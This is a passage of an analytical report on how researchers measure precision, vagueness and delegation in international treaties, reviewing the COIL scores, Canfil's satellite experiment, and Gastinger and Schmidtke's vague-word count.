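The Continent of International Law project, or COIL, gives each treaty in its random sample a single precision score. The 234 agreements consist of 103 on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security. Koremenos and Hong, in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, a working paper, describe how the coders worked. (A "dummy" is a variable that equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else.)

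The coders mainly asked how easy it would be to tell whether a party was complying. They then chose one of four values for the agreement's main requirements, prohibitions and permissions. Koremenos and Hong illustrate the scale mostly with single provisions.

| Score | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Very precise | 1962 International Coffee Agreement: exporting members may not exceed the quotas set out in an appendix |
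| 3 | Somewhat precise | Antarctic Treaty: a ban on military measures, with some examples but no complete list |
| 2 | Somewhat vague | African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights: a right to express opinions "within the law" |
| 1 | Very vague | African Charter: a right to civil and political rights, with neither term defined |

This question is more practical than the five-step ladder because coders always judge whether an observer could tell compliance from violation. But the African Charter appears in two rows, and the dataset has only one value per agreement, so coders have to weigh provisions against each other in their heads. They also count the amount of detail given to each behaviour as a sign of precision. One of the paper's examples of high precision is an agreement between the United States and Ecuador on educational exchange, whose article on funding runs to more than a page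 and gives amounts and exchange rates. That detail makes it easy to check the funding, but not the quality of the exchanges.

Most coders had 9 to 12 months of training in a university course. Two of them coded each agreement independently and then resolved their differences in a supervised discussion. Because precision calls for more judgement than most of the project's questions, a third coder then went through all 234 agreements looking only at precision. He changed the scores of about 35 (15%), only one of them by more than one step. This suggests that the coders rarely confused vague treaties with precise ones, but often had trouble choosing between neighbouring values. The third reading probably made the scores more consistent, but it also means that they all reflect one person's sense of where the borders between values lie. COIL's *Data Files* page has the project's glossary and list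 of questions, so other researchers can try the same procedure.

Koremenos and Hong report these results, as percentages of each issue area:

| Issue area | Very vague | Somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0 | 2 | 62 | 36 |
| Environment | 2 | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| Human rights | 7 | 32 | 46 | 15 |
| Security | 2 | 17 | 45 | 36 |
| All | 2 | 15 | 53 | 30 |

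Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, reports very or somewhat vague language in 2% of economics agreements and almost 40% of human rights agreements (about 2 of 103 and 16 of 41). The difference is too large to be chance, but the human rights group is small, so moving one agreement between "somewhat vague" and "somewhat precise" changes that group's figure by more than two percentage points.

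The gap also looks smaller when the codes are averaged. Koremenos writes in *The Continent of International Law* that the average economics agreement is "far more precise" than the average human rights agreement. If the four values are treated as equally spaced, the averages are about 3.3 for economics and 2.7 for human rights. Both are closest to "somewhat precise", which is also how she describes the average agreement in the whole sample. The groups differ most in how many vague agreements they contain.

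### Why human rights treaties are vaguer

Koremenos and Hong argue that human rights treaties are vague because vague wording solves a particular bargaining problem, not because governments do not mean them. They distinguish distribution problems, in which several deals would work but the parties strongly prefer different ones, from coordination problems, in which the parties gain only if they all settle on exactly the same outcome.

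Arms control between rival superpowers involves coordination. If a treaty said only "reduce ballistic weapons", one side might cut far more than the other and end up worse off than with no treaty, so both sides want exact numbers. By contrast, a state that protects everyone under 18 from child labour still gains from a treaty with a state that protects only those under 15, though it would prefer the other state to do more. Vague wording lets both join without changing their laws, and it can still put pressure on states with much lower standards.

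The American Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". When states negotiated it, 12 of the 23 members of the Organization of American States permitted abortion in some cases. The words "in general" let each member interpret this protection in a way it could defend at home. A coder who scores each provision would record the effect of those two words, which might not change a single score for the whole treaty.

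Koremenos and Hong then test whether the subject of human rights still predicts vagueness after controlling for these bargaining problems. They use an ordinal logit, a statistical model for ordered categories. The last column, added here, converts the model's coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio of 0.25 means that a human rights agreement's odds of being in a higher precision category are a quarter of a security agreement's.

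| The model accounts for | Human rights coefficient (standard error) | Odds compared with security agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Issue area only | −1.37 (0.51) | 0.25 |
| Issue area and number of parties | −1.13 (0.56) | 0.32 |
| Issue area, number of parties and bargaining problems | −0.60 (0.58) | 0.55 |

In the last model, agreements with a coordination problem are much more precise than those with only a distribution problem, with a coefficient of 1.85, or about six times the odds. The human rights coefficient is no longer statistically significant, and the authors conclude that it practically disappears.

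This goes further than the estimates support. A coefficient of −0.60 still means roughly half the odds. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one as large as the original −1.37. The two explanations are also hard to tell apart in this sample. By the project's coding, 51% of human rights agreements have a distribution problem without a coordination problem, and no economics agreement does. The coders also had to infer these problems from each agreement's substantive goals and from historical research. Separate people coded the design of the agreements, which limits the risk of circular reasoning, but Koremenos took part in both stages.

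The results still count against treating low precision as a sign of bad faith. States may choose vague wording because they disagree about details and can accept the disagreement. A coder who finds a vague text therefore needs other evidence to say why the drafters chose that wording.

### Looking for specific targets

A coder can avoid some of these judgement calls by looking for one visible feature, such as a numerical target. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. One of their variables is the "specificity of obligations", and their main example is a clear-cut quantitative target. The 1992 climate convention mostly requires reporting and review, while the later Kyoto Protocol sets numerical emission cuts for a particular group of countries, with a deadline.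 A coder can tell the two apart quickly, and two coders should usually agree.

Bernauer and colleagues tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members. They found that treaties with specific obligations had fewer ratifications, that monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, and that offers of financial or technical assistance raised participation.

It is less clear that precision caused the drop in ratifications. An exact target usually requires countries to do something, and Bernauer and colleagues expect specific obligations to deter states partly because they cost more to implement. Their measure therefore mixes precision with stringency, which Abbott and colleagues deliberately kept apart. A treaty that required every country to stay below twice its current emissions would set an exact target but require no change from most of them. To separate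 the two effects, a researcher would need to record how far each target is from what countries already do.

Searching for targets can also miss precise provisions that contain no number. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is precise because everyone can tell whether a country has carried out such a test. The search can overstate precision too, as with Kyoto, whose numerical cuts applied to only some of its members, so coding the whole treaty as "specific" would be wrong for the rest. Target-based coding is best used as a quick and fairly reliable measure of one kind of precision.

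### Vagueness and generality

All of these measures place a text on a single scale from imprecise to precise. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that this scale combines two properties of language, vagueness and generality, which can have opposite effects. A term is vague when its category has unclear boundaries. People can disagree endlessly about whether an orbit is "high", because the word has no fixed threshold. A term is general when its category is broad. "Vehicle" is more general than "car", because every car is a vehicle but not every vehicle is a car.

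The standard legal example is a rule against vehicles in the park, made famous by the philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Canfil imagines that a park in 1885 had instead banned "horse-drawn carriages". The rule would have kept out horse carts and allowed baby carriages, which was probably what the drafters wanted. The first "horseless carriage" appeared a year later, and the park would have had to amend its rule to keep it out. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered cars without any change, because most people would agree that a car is a vehicle.

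Canfil expects general terms to make readers agree on a restrictive reading when a new technology appears, which he calls convergent flexibility. Vague terms support both a strict and a lenient reading, so he expects each side to choose the one that suits it. His argument relies partly on the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. A ban on a broader category therefore leaves less permitted. In an exception or a permission, however, a general term would make the text more lenient, so a coder who records generality should also record whether the clause forbids or allows something.

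In practice, general terms often have vague edges. "Vehicles" clearly covers cars but leaves doubt about baby carriages, and Hart himself used the rule to discuss doubtful cases such as bicycles and roller skates. Canfil accepts that a word can be both general and vague, and treats the two as separate dimensions. Some invented park rules show the four combinations:

| | Clear boundary | Unclear boundary |
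|---|---|---|
| **Narrow category** | No horse-drawn carriages | No unusually large horse-drawn carriages |
| **Broad category** | Nothing with wheels | Nothing that spoils the park |

The rule "nothing with wheels" is hard to score on a single scale. Canfil counts generality as a form of imprecision, so the rule would lose points for breadth. A COIL coder would probably call it very precise, because a park keeper could apply it to almost any object at a glance. The two coders would then score the same text differently without either making a mistake. Scoring the breadth of the category and the clarity of its boundary separately would avoid the problem.

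### The satellite experiment

To test his theory, Canfil invented a treaty and asked 450 people with legal training to apply it. He recruited them through national security law societies at five American law schools. All had completed at least a year of graduate legal study, 41% reported some experience practicing law, and a third were not American. Each wrote an advisory brief in a contest with about $25,000 in prizes. The median participant spent more than two hours on the task and wrote about 600 words. Canfil registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

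The scenario is set in 2039. Under a treaty called the Orbital Convention, each country may have up to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, while "permitted" satellites do not count towards the limit. All countries have ratified it, and it has no withdrawal clause and no procedure for settling disputes. One country has developed a satellite, the XNS, and deploying it as a restricted satellite would put the country over its limit. Participants had to decide whether the treaty restricts the XNS.

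Canfil varied three things, each with two versions, and randomly assigned about 56 participants to each of the eight combinations.

| What varied | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Ordinary: the XNS differs from earlier satellites only in small ways | Novel: it follows a path that never exactly repeats, shaped by the gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon together |
| Treaty wording | Specific definition of a restricted satellite | Imprecise definition |
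| Client | A neutral registration authority that wants an unbiased assessment | The government that invented the XNS and regards it as a top national priority |

The wording differed in four clauses. In two of them, Canfil used WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to replace a specific term with a more general one. For example, he replaced "planetary barycenter", the centre of mass around which a planet's satellite moves, with "gravitational centerpoint". In the other two clauses, he replaced precise wording with vague wording.

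Participants said whether the XNS was restricted, permitted or impossible to classify, and how confident they were. The main outcome is the product of the two answers, on a seven-point scale centred on zero that presumably runs from −3 to +3. Positive numbers mean "restricted" and negative ones mean "permitted".

### What the coefficients measure

Canfil estimates how the score depends on the wording, the technology and the client. Leaving out background characteristics, his model is:

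score = constant + a × novel + b × specific + c × (novel × specific) + d × government client

"Novel", "specific" and "government client" each equal 1 when that version applies and 0 otherwise. Switching from the imprecise to the specific wording changes the expected score by b for an ordinary satellite and by b + c for a novel one, so c measures how much the effect of specific wording depends on the technology being new.

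The article's main text describes three estimates in words without matching them to terms in the equation, so the matching is a matter of interpretation.

| Estimate | Probable term | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.659 (p < 0.001) | b | Specific wording makes readers more confident that the treaty restricts an ordinary satellite |
| −4.837 (p < 0.001) | c | That effect changes sharply when the satellite is novel |
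| −0.272 (p > 0.1) | d | Advisers to the interested government give slightly more lenient answers, but the difference could be chance |

The value −4.837 cannot be any group's average answer, because the lowest possible answer is −3. If it is c, the effect of specific wording on a novel satellite is 1.659 − 4.837 = −3.178, which would move the average answer more than three points towards "permitted", or about half the scale. Under the imprecise wording, participants leaned towards "restricted" for both kinds of satellite.

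This is strong evidence that exact wording can stop covering new cases. The size of the number is less surprising given that Canfil wrote a definition that refers to planets and then described a satellite that also orbits around the Sun's gravity. Lawyers were right to notice the mismatch. A different specific definition, such as one covering any object above a certain mass in any orbit, might have survived the same change. The experiment shows that a precise rule fails when it is precise about the wrong feature, and drafters cannot always know which feature that will be.

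The evidence about generality is weaker. The imprecise version mixed two general clauses with two vague ones, so none of the eight groups read a text that was only general or only vague. Canfil mixed them deliberately, reasoning that vagueness encourages evasion, so if readers still reached a restrictive answer, generality must have outweighed it. But this assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test. A vague clause can also be stretched to cover a new satellite, so the vague clauses may have contributed to the restrictive answers. The design cannot show that vagueness makes lawyers disagree or how much of the result comes from generality.

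A cleaner design would have four versions of the treaty: specific, general only, vague only, and both. With two technologies and two clients, that makes 16 groups. The same 450 people would give about 28 per group, half as many as before, so the estimates would be less certain. Dropping the ordinary satellite would bring the number of groups back to eight, and the experiment would still test the main disagreement about new technology.

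Canfil's claim that readers converge also needs a measure of how much they agree. His main outcome is an average, and an average of 1 could mean that everyone was mildly confident that the treaty restricts the satellite, or that two thirds were very sure it does (3) and one third were very sure it does not (−3). The spread of answers within each group would distinguish the two. Canfil relies instead on the small gap between the answers of people advising the neutral authority and people advising the government. This gap shows that advisers with an interest in a lenient answer did not give one much more often, but colleagues advising the same client may still have disagreed with each other.

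The small gap is still interesting because the government client had made its wishes clear. Canfil analysed the essays with structural topic models, which group words that tend to occur together and estimate whether each topic is more common in one experimental condition. Among advisers who favoured restriction, those advising the neutral authority mostly wrote about the plain meaning of the text. Those advising the government wrote more about credibility and legitimacy, apparently warning that other countries would see a lenient reading as bad faith. Participants who read the imprecise treaty reasoned by analogy and from the drafters' intentions, while those who read the specific treaty tended to say that only an amendment could restrict the novel satellite.

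It is uncertain how far this carries over to real governments. The contest rewarded clear and persuasive writing, and a well-known law professor had agreed to be named as a judge. Participants could lose a prize by writing a strained argument, but they did not risk losing a job by giving a minister unwelcome advice. Canfil himself notes that governments differ in whether they use lawyers to find out what is allowed or to defend decisions they have already made.

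### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

Canfil then looks at two treaties on chemical weapons to see whether his results apply outside the laboratory. The 1925 Geneva Protocol has fewer than 350 words. It condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all "analogous liquids, materials or devices", but does not mention tear gas. In 1965 the world learned that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new and much stronger kinds of tear gas in combat. American officials argued that the gases were humane because they were not designed to kill. Other governments replied that the Protocol makes no exception for non-lethal gases.

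The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Under President Nixon, it wanted to join so it could gain more influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. An official review in 1969 found that the balance of opinion probably favoured the broad reading, and only two US allies, Australia and Portugal, would openly support the American one. President Ford later issued an executive order renouncing the use of tear gas in war, and the United States ratified the Protocol. Canfil concludes that the treaty's general wording left the United States without a credible argument.

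The case partly supports Canfil. The general wording made it easy for other states to include a gas that the drafters had not discussed. But "analogous" is vague as well as general, and the dispute lasted about ten years, a long time for wording that is supposed to help readers agree. The United States also conceded less than he suggests. Its executive order renounced first use of tear gas as a matter of national policy, with exceptions for defensive uses that save lives, and did not accept that the Protocol required this. The Vietnam War was also unpopular abroad, and Nixon had his own reasons to join the treaty, so it is hard to say how much the wording contributed.

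### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil presents the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention as the opposite case. It is more than 200 pages long, and he writes that it lists every banned substance by its chemical structure. The list did not include novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had secretly developed. In March 2018 an attacker used novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England, and his daughter. Canfil argues that because novichok was not listed, other members could not accuse Russia of violating the Convention and had to amend it instead.

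The Convention contradicts this account. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals, except those intended for purposes the Convention allows and held in types and quantities that fit those purposes. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Neither definition is limited to the chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules, which identify chemicals for verification measures such as declarations and inspections. Poisoning someone with novichok was therefore already the use of a chemical weapon, which Article I forbids to every member. In March 2018 the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States said in a joint statement that any such use by a member state clearly violated the Convention.

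Canfil suggests that a general ban on "all weaponizable nerve agents" would have removed Russia's excuse, but Article II is already broader than that. On the correct reading, the case fits his theory better than it does in his own account, because Article II's general definition covered a chemical that its drafters had not listed. The definition did not prevent the attack, but that is a matter of compliance rather than clarity.

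Some of the article's facts about the attack are also wrong. Canfil writes that Skripal, his daughter and four other people died, but both Skripals survived. Dawn Sturgess died that July after contact with novichok from a discarded perfume bottle. Canfil also writes that everyone agreed Russia was responsible, but Russia denied it. The main dispute was over who carried out the attack, and no definition of a chemical weapon could have settled that.

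The schedules do illustrate his point about specific wording. After the attack, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals that covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible structures. Russia's counterproposal would have limited those families to seven structures. The new entries took effect in June 2020. Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a novichok agent that was still not on the list. Inspectors need a list to know which chemicals governments must declare, but a list of structures will always be open to this kind of evasion.

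The Convention has a general ban and a specific verification system, so a single precision score cannot describe both. A coder who judged the treaty by its length and schedules would call it very precise and might conclude, as Canfil did, that unlisted chemicals are allowed. Someone who read only Article II would find a broad category that covers chemicals according to their intended purpose. It is safer to find the clause that contains the ban, score it separately from the annexes, and check what legal purpose each annex serves.

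## Measuring imprecision by counting vague words

Coders who score treaties by reading them need months of training, and they still disagree about neighbouring values on the scale. Software that counts words produces the same score every time and can process another thousand pages with little extra effort. Two political scientists, Markus Gastinger and Henning Schmidtke, built a dictionary-based measure of imprecision, partly because scholars had described the European Union both as highly precise and as deliberately imprecise. Their measure is the share, from 0 to 1, of a document's sentences that contain at least one word from a fixed list of vague words.

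### Building the word list

Gastinger and Schmidtke started from the two articles that set out the legalization scheme in 2000, *The Concept of Legalization* and Abbott and Snidal's companion piece. They collected the 473 articles, mostly in international relations and law, that cited either one and had at least five citations themselves. They then looked for words that scholars in these articles had treated as signs of imprecise drafting. Seven words form the core of the list: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". Synonyms from the *Oxford Thesaurus of English* brought the total to 54.

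The list therefore records what scholars regard as vague, and scholars tend to reuse one another's examples. Gastinger and Schmidtke deliberately left out many clearly imprecise expressions, such as "common interest", "good faith" and "opinion", and kept only the words they think states habitually choose when they want to leave room for interpretation. Linguists find some fuzziness in most words, so a complete list would need every adjective that comes in degrees and many nouns. Nearly every sentence would then count as vague, and the score would no longer separate one treaty from another.

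### From words to a score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the body of the treaty, without its preamble, annexes and protocols.
2. Split it into sentences at the punctuation marks, including colons and semicolons.
3. Drop every sentence of four words or fewer.
4. Mark each remaining sentence that contains at least one of the 54 words.
5. Divide the number of marked sentences by the number of remaining sentences.

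As a formula:

imprecise-sentence share = sentences with at least one listed word ÷ all sentences of five words or more

A sentence with any listed words counts once, however many it has. Gastinger and Schmidtke take this rule from linguists who describe vagueness as contagious, because a sentence built on a vague expression is usually vague itself. For example, "The parties shall provide adequate funding" is vague because "adequate" has no sharp boundary.

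A vague sentence can still settle most cases. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argued that vague language leaves some, but not all, requirements of the law indeterminate. A ban on "substantial" gifts to officials clearly covers a house and clearly does not cover a cup of coffee. The one-word rule detects that a sentence is vague but does not measure how many real cases are borderline.

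Article 12 of the constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, is short enough to score by hand. In the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), paragraph 1 imposes a duty, and paragraphs 2 and 3 grant permissions.

| Paragraph | Content | Core word | Marked as imprecise? |
|---|---|---|---|
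| 1 | The ILO shall cooperate with other international organisations | none | No |
| 2 | The ILO may make appropriate arrangements for their representatives to join its debates without a vote | appropriate | Yes |
| 3 | The ILO may make suitable arrangements for consulting non-governmental organisations, as it thinks desirable | none | No |

With the seven core words, the score is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. Paragraph 3 leaves the ILO as much freedom as paragraph 2, which is a reason to add synonyms such as "suitable" to the list, raising the score to 67%. Paragraph 1 counts as precise under either list, although "cooperate" does not specify how much cooperation is enough. The score for a three-sentence passage can take only four values (0, 33, 67 and 100%), so the measure suits long documents better than single articles.

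### Seventy-six founding treaties

Gastinger and Schmidtke applied the measure to the founding texts of 76 international organisations in the Measure of International Authority dataset. Each organisation has at least three member states, 50 permanent staff and a decision-making body that meets every year. The texts contain almost 20,000 sentences. On average, 9.3% of an organisation's sentences are imprecise, which fits the view of Abbott and colleagues that much of international law is quite precise.

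In practice, the score is largely a count of three words, "necessary", "appropriate" and "reasonable". They appear in more than 1,500 imprecise sentences, while the next seven most frequent words together add only about 500. Of the core words, only "critical" is missing from the top ten, and the most frequent synonym, "sufficient", comes sixth. Some of the vague words appear in important provisions. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for instance, has a vague threshold of gravity that gives the court wide discretion over which cases to take.

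Scores in the sample range from zero, for the 1967 declaration that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to 23.4%, for the Helsinki Final Act, from which the OSCE developed. Gastinger and Schmidtke regard these extremes as evidence that the measure works. Five governments agreed on the ASEAN text in a few meetings with little controversy, and they did not want the new body to develop too dynamically. Cold War rivals negotiated the Helsinki text for more than two years, in thousands of sessions, and disputed individual words.

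Some qualitative codings differ from the results of counting vague words. Abbott and colleagues judged the Helsinki Final Act at least moderately precise, but the count ranks it as the least precise of 76 texts.

### Major powers and delegation

Gastinger and Schmidtke then used a regression to examine which kinds of organisation have vaguer founding texts. They expected powerful states to demand room to interpret the rules in their own favour as a condition of taking part. They also expected states that delegate decisions to an independent secretariat to give it a loose mandate, so that it can respond to unforeseen events. They expected pooling, which means giving up the national veto or accepting binding decisions, to make texts more precise, because a state that can be outvoted has reason to want exact terms.

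| Feature | Expected effect on imprecision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one major power among the founders | Higher | 15 percentage points higher, significant |
| Delegation, from lowest to highest | Higher | 20 percentage points higher, significant |
| Number of founding states | Higher | Not significant |
| Pooling, from lowest to highest | Lower | Not significant |

The estimated effect sizes are questionable. In a model that adds effects together, an organisation with one major power and the highest delegation should score 35 points above an otherwise identical one with neither, but the whole sample spans only 23.4 points. The direction of the two effects is better supported than their size, and Gastinger and Schmidtke claim only correlations.

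Gastinger and Schmidtke's main findings held when they left out organisations founded before 1945, removed three outliers (the OSCE, the International Criminal Court and the African Union), used only the seven core words, or deleted each core word in turn. When they replaced their measure of power, the number of major powers among the founders also predicted imprecision, but a finer index of how unevenly the members share power did not. They infer that only major powers are strong enough to shape the wording, but the result may also depend on how one defines an unequal membership.

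The most informative check counted vague words instead of sentences containing them. Gastinger and Schmidtke divided the number of listed vague words by all words in the treaty, after removing very common ones such as "the". This measure does not assume that one vague word makes a whole sentence vague. It correlates with the sentence measure at 0.93, so the two share about 86% of their variation. The result for major powers held. The result for delegation did not reach conventional significance (p = 0.107), which is a small change in the evidence but makes that finding somewhat weaker for anyone who doubts the assumption about sentences.

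Delegation and vague words could also go together for a more mundane reason, even if nobody bargained over vagueness. A treaty that sets up an active secretariat needs clauses telling it to take "necessary" steps or make "appropriate" arrangements, while a treaty without one has less use for them.

Such results can shift considerably in a small sample. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, Schmidtke and Gastinger's *Explaining Textual Ambiguity in International Organization*, reported that states with common-law traditions tend to write more ambiguous treaties, based on a sample of 71. In the later version, with 76 treaties, that effect is not statistically significant.

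### A perfect score for a vague promise

ASEAN's score of zero is the clearest sign that the measure can miss imprecision. The ASEAN declaration (1967) sets seven aims, among them to speed up economic growth, to promote "active collaboration" on matters of "common interest" and to "explore all avenues" for closer cooperation. A coder who asked whether an observer could tell compliance from violation would find a few checkable items, such as an annual meeting of foreign ministers, but it is hard to imagine what would violate the seven aims. The last article declares that the members will "bind themselves together in friendship and cooperation", and the measure counts that sentence as precise.

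The declaration also allows special meetings "as required". This phrase means much the same as "as necessary", but it is evidently not on the list, since the text scores zero.

The zero is even less informative because the declaration is short. Its operative part has about 16 sentences when split at punctuation. If each sentence independently had the average 9.3% chance of containing a listed word, a text of this length would score zero about one time in five (0.907^16 ≈ 0.21).

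Gastinger and Schmidtke anticipated part of this objection. They accept that ASEAN can be called fuzzy because its founding text is short and creates no strong secretariat or decision procedure, but they say that they measure only the ambiguity of the language. They add that the score does not simply follow length, since it correlates only weakly with the number of sentences (0.2, p = 0.09). The first reply is consistent, but it narrows the claim. In the legalization scheme, precision means defining conduct, and a document can contain no hedging words and still fail to do that. The second reply concerns the sample as a whole and does not resolve the problem with the shortest texts.

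### "Necessary" and other words in context

A count of vague words treats "necessary" the same whether it loosens a duty or tightens one. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), the Helsinki text, contains the phrase "where necessary, they will take appropriate measures", which lets each government decide whether to act and how. In the European Convention on Human Rights, the phrase "necessary in a democratic society" limits the exceptions to certain rights, and a court supervises how governments use those exceptions.

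Gastinger and Schmidtke reply that states express a strict requirement with "shall", and that "necessary" often appears in clear hedges such as "if deemed necessary". They also say that their statistical results do not depend on this or any other single word. This answers the objection for the regression, which averages over 76 treaties, but a particular document's imprecision score can still be too high if its drafters used "necessary" to set a strict test.

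The Helsinki principle on human rights shows that a sentence can contain a listed word without giving governments more latitude. Two of its nine sentences contain core words, so it scores 22%, close to the figure for the whole Final Act. One commits the states to promote the exercise of rights that are "essential" for a person's development. The other calls respect for rights an "essential factor" for the peace and well-being "necessary" to friendly relations. In both, the listed words explain why rights matter. The score also depends on which synonyms are listed. Adding "fundamental", a common synonym of "essential", would mark three more sentences merely because they mention "fundamental freedoms", and the score would rise to 56%.

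### Broad nouns and equal weights

The list misses imprecision that comes from broad nouns such as "measures", "arrangements" and "cooperation", which can cover almost anything. It would also miss the difference between banning "vehicles" and banning "horse-drawn carriages", because it looks for vagueness and not for generality. Gastinger and Schmidtke have a fair reason for keeping the list short, but as a result a treaty made up of broad nouns and no hedging adjectives scores as precise.

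Every marked sentence also counts equally. In the Final Act, the states intend to examine journalists' visa requests "within a suitable and reasonable time scale", wording that a government could use to keep a reporter out for months. That clause adds as much to the score as the remark that rights are essential. Vague words differ in strength too. *When Vagueness Meets Imprecision*, a post on a contract-drafting website, calls "substantial" so broad that it is effectively unusable, and places other vague terms on a spectrum that careful drafters can sometimes divide.

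Gastinger and Schmidtke agree that imprecision may matter more in some sentences than in others, but they have not found an effective way to weight sentences. They suggest that researchers could instead score selected provisions, such as the human rights clauses of several agreements.

Punctuation also distorts the score. Suppose a treaty says "Each member shall, as appropriate, take the following steps:" and lists five steps separated by semicolons. The hedge applies to all five, but the software counts six sentences and marks only the first, for a score of 17%. The same list written with commas and no colon would be one sentence and score 100%.

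### Binding and non-binding texts

The measure excludes legal status by design. Gastinger and Schmidtke compare a promise that the parties "shall substantially increase exports" with one that they "endeavor to increase exports by 20 percent". The first is binding but vague, and the second is exact but only urges an effort. The count correctly marks the first as imprecise and the second as precise, but a low score does not show that a commitment is strong.

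This matters for the sample because the texts at both ends of the scale lack the usual form of a treaty. The states that adopted the Final Act ruled out registering it as a treaty. *1967 ASEAN Declaration*, the entry for ASEAN's founding text in the treaty database of the Centre for International Law in Singapore, gives the entry into force as "Not Applicable". Vague wording may have a different purpose in such texts, since no state risks a lawsuit over them. Anyone who uses the score to compare commitments therefore has to code obligation separately and report both.

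### Texts written by one party

Gastinger and Schmidtke say the measure works in principle on any written document, but they recommend it to other fields for documents that negotiators have drafted carefully, so that each word carries information. They tested it on founding treaties because states bargain hard over them, and reasoned that if it failed there, it could not be trusted elsewhere. But success on treaties is weak evidence that it works on a company policy or a code of conduct, which has one author.

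The main difference is what a vague word indicates. In a negotiated text, "appropriate" often marks a point that the parties could not settle or that one party insisted on keeping open. In a text with one author, no other party asked for a firmer word. "Appropriate" may come from a cautious legal department, a template, or a real wish to keep options open, and counting the word does not distinguish between these. The author can also revise the text alone, so if outsiders began to publish scores, a company could replace "appropriate" with a synonym that is not on the list and improve its score without promising anything more.

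Contracts also use different vague words from treaties. *A New Taxonomy of Vagueness in Contracts*, from the same website on drafting, lists "reasonable", "prompt", "material", "negligent", "satisfactory" and "workmanlike" as vague adjectives that readers judge by what a reasonable person would think. Only "reasonable" is among the seven core words, so a list built from studies of treaties is likely to miss some of the hedging in commercial documents. Using such a list can also lead to precise language being counted as hedging. If a company calls its highest risk level "critical", every sentence that names the level will count as imprecise, however exactly the company defines it. This problem would not be apparent from the treaty results, because "critical" is the one core word that rarely appears in them.

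The score also depends on how much of a document is background. The body of a treaty consists mostly of provisions, whereas a company document often mixes commitments with background and explanation. A policy with 20 commitments, half of them containing a listed word, scores 50%. If the company adds 180 sentences of background and nine of those contain a listed word, the score falls to 19 out of 200, or 9.5%, about the same as the average founding treaty, even though the commitments have not changed. Scoring only the sentences that contain commitments avoids this, but somebody has to pick them out, which brings back some of the human judgement that the word list was meant to replace.

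A researcher who wants to apply the method to another kind of document could build a new list from documents of that kind and have readers check a sample of the hits. Another option is to use large language models instead of a list. Cross and Schoonvelde do this in *Set in stone?* to measure the precision of what ministers say in debates in the Council of the European Union, where each speaker chooses the words alone, and they validate the results against human coding. A model can take context into account, so in principle it can tell a "necessary" that limits an exception from one that loosens a duty. But researchers then depend on a particular model and prompt, and a later model may score the same speech differently, whereas a fixed list of 54 words always gives the same count.

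## Coding delegation and discretion: who interprets and applies the text

Two treaties may both require "appropriate" measures and so receive the same precision score, but they will work very differently if a court decides what is appropriate under one and each government decides for itself under the other. A code for delegation records that difference. Scholars of international agreements code delegation from the institutions that an agreement sets up. A related measure in studies of legislation estimates how much discretion a statute leaves to the officials who carry it out.

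### The two delegation ladders

Abbott and colleagues give separate lists of indicators for settling disputes and for making and implementing rules, each ordered from most to least delegation. The step numbers below were added for this report. The examples come from the article's discussion, which does not tie most of them to a particular step.

| Step | Dispute resolution | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
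| 1 | Courts with binding decisions, general jurisdiction, direct access for private parties, power to interpret and supplement the rules, and jurisdiction for domestic courts too | European Court of Justice |
| 2 | Courts whose jurisdiction, access or authority is limited or depends on consent | International Court of Justice |
| 3 | Binding arbitration | Iran–United States Claims Tribunal |
| 4 | Non-binding arbitration | Panels under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade |
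| 5 | Conciliation or mediation | Conciliation under the Law of the Sea Convention |
| 6 | Institutionalized bargaining | |
| 7 | Pure political bargaining | |

| Step | Rule-making and implementation | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Binding regulations; centralized enforcement | UN Security Council measures against Iraq |
| 2 | Binding regulations with consent or opt-out | European Commission regulations that need the member states' assent |
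| 3 | Binding internal policies; approval of enforcement by individual states | World Bank lending policies |
| 4 | Coordination standards | Technical rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization |
| 5 | Draft conventions; monitoring and publicity | Conventions that the International Labour Organization drafts |
| 6 | Recommendations; confidential monitoring | |
| 7 | Normative statements | |
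| 8 | Forum for negotiations | |

The top step for courts, step 1, combines five features, and few courts have all of them. According to Abbott and colleagues, even the European Court of Justice hears private parties mainly through national courts, so a literal coder would hesitate to give it step 1. A separate variable for who may bring a case avoids this problem. Access also matters in its own right, because a court that only governments can approach will hear few complaints that embarrass governments.

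Several steps of the other ladder pair a power to make rules with a power to check compliance. An organisation that issues only recommendations but publishes the names of governments that ignore them fits step 5 for one power and step 6 for the other. Coders can score the two powers separately here as well.

### Vague rules with and without an interpreter

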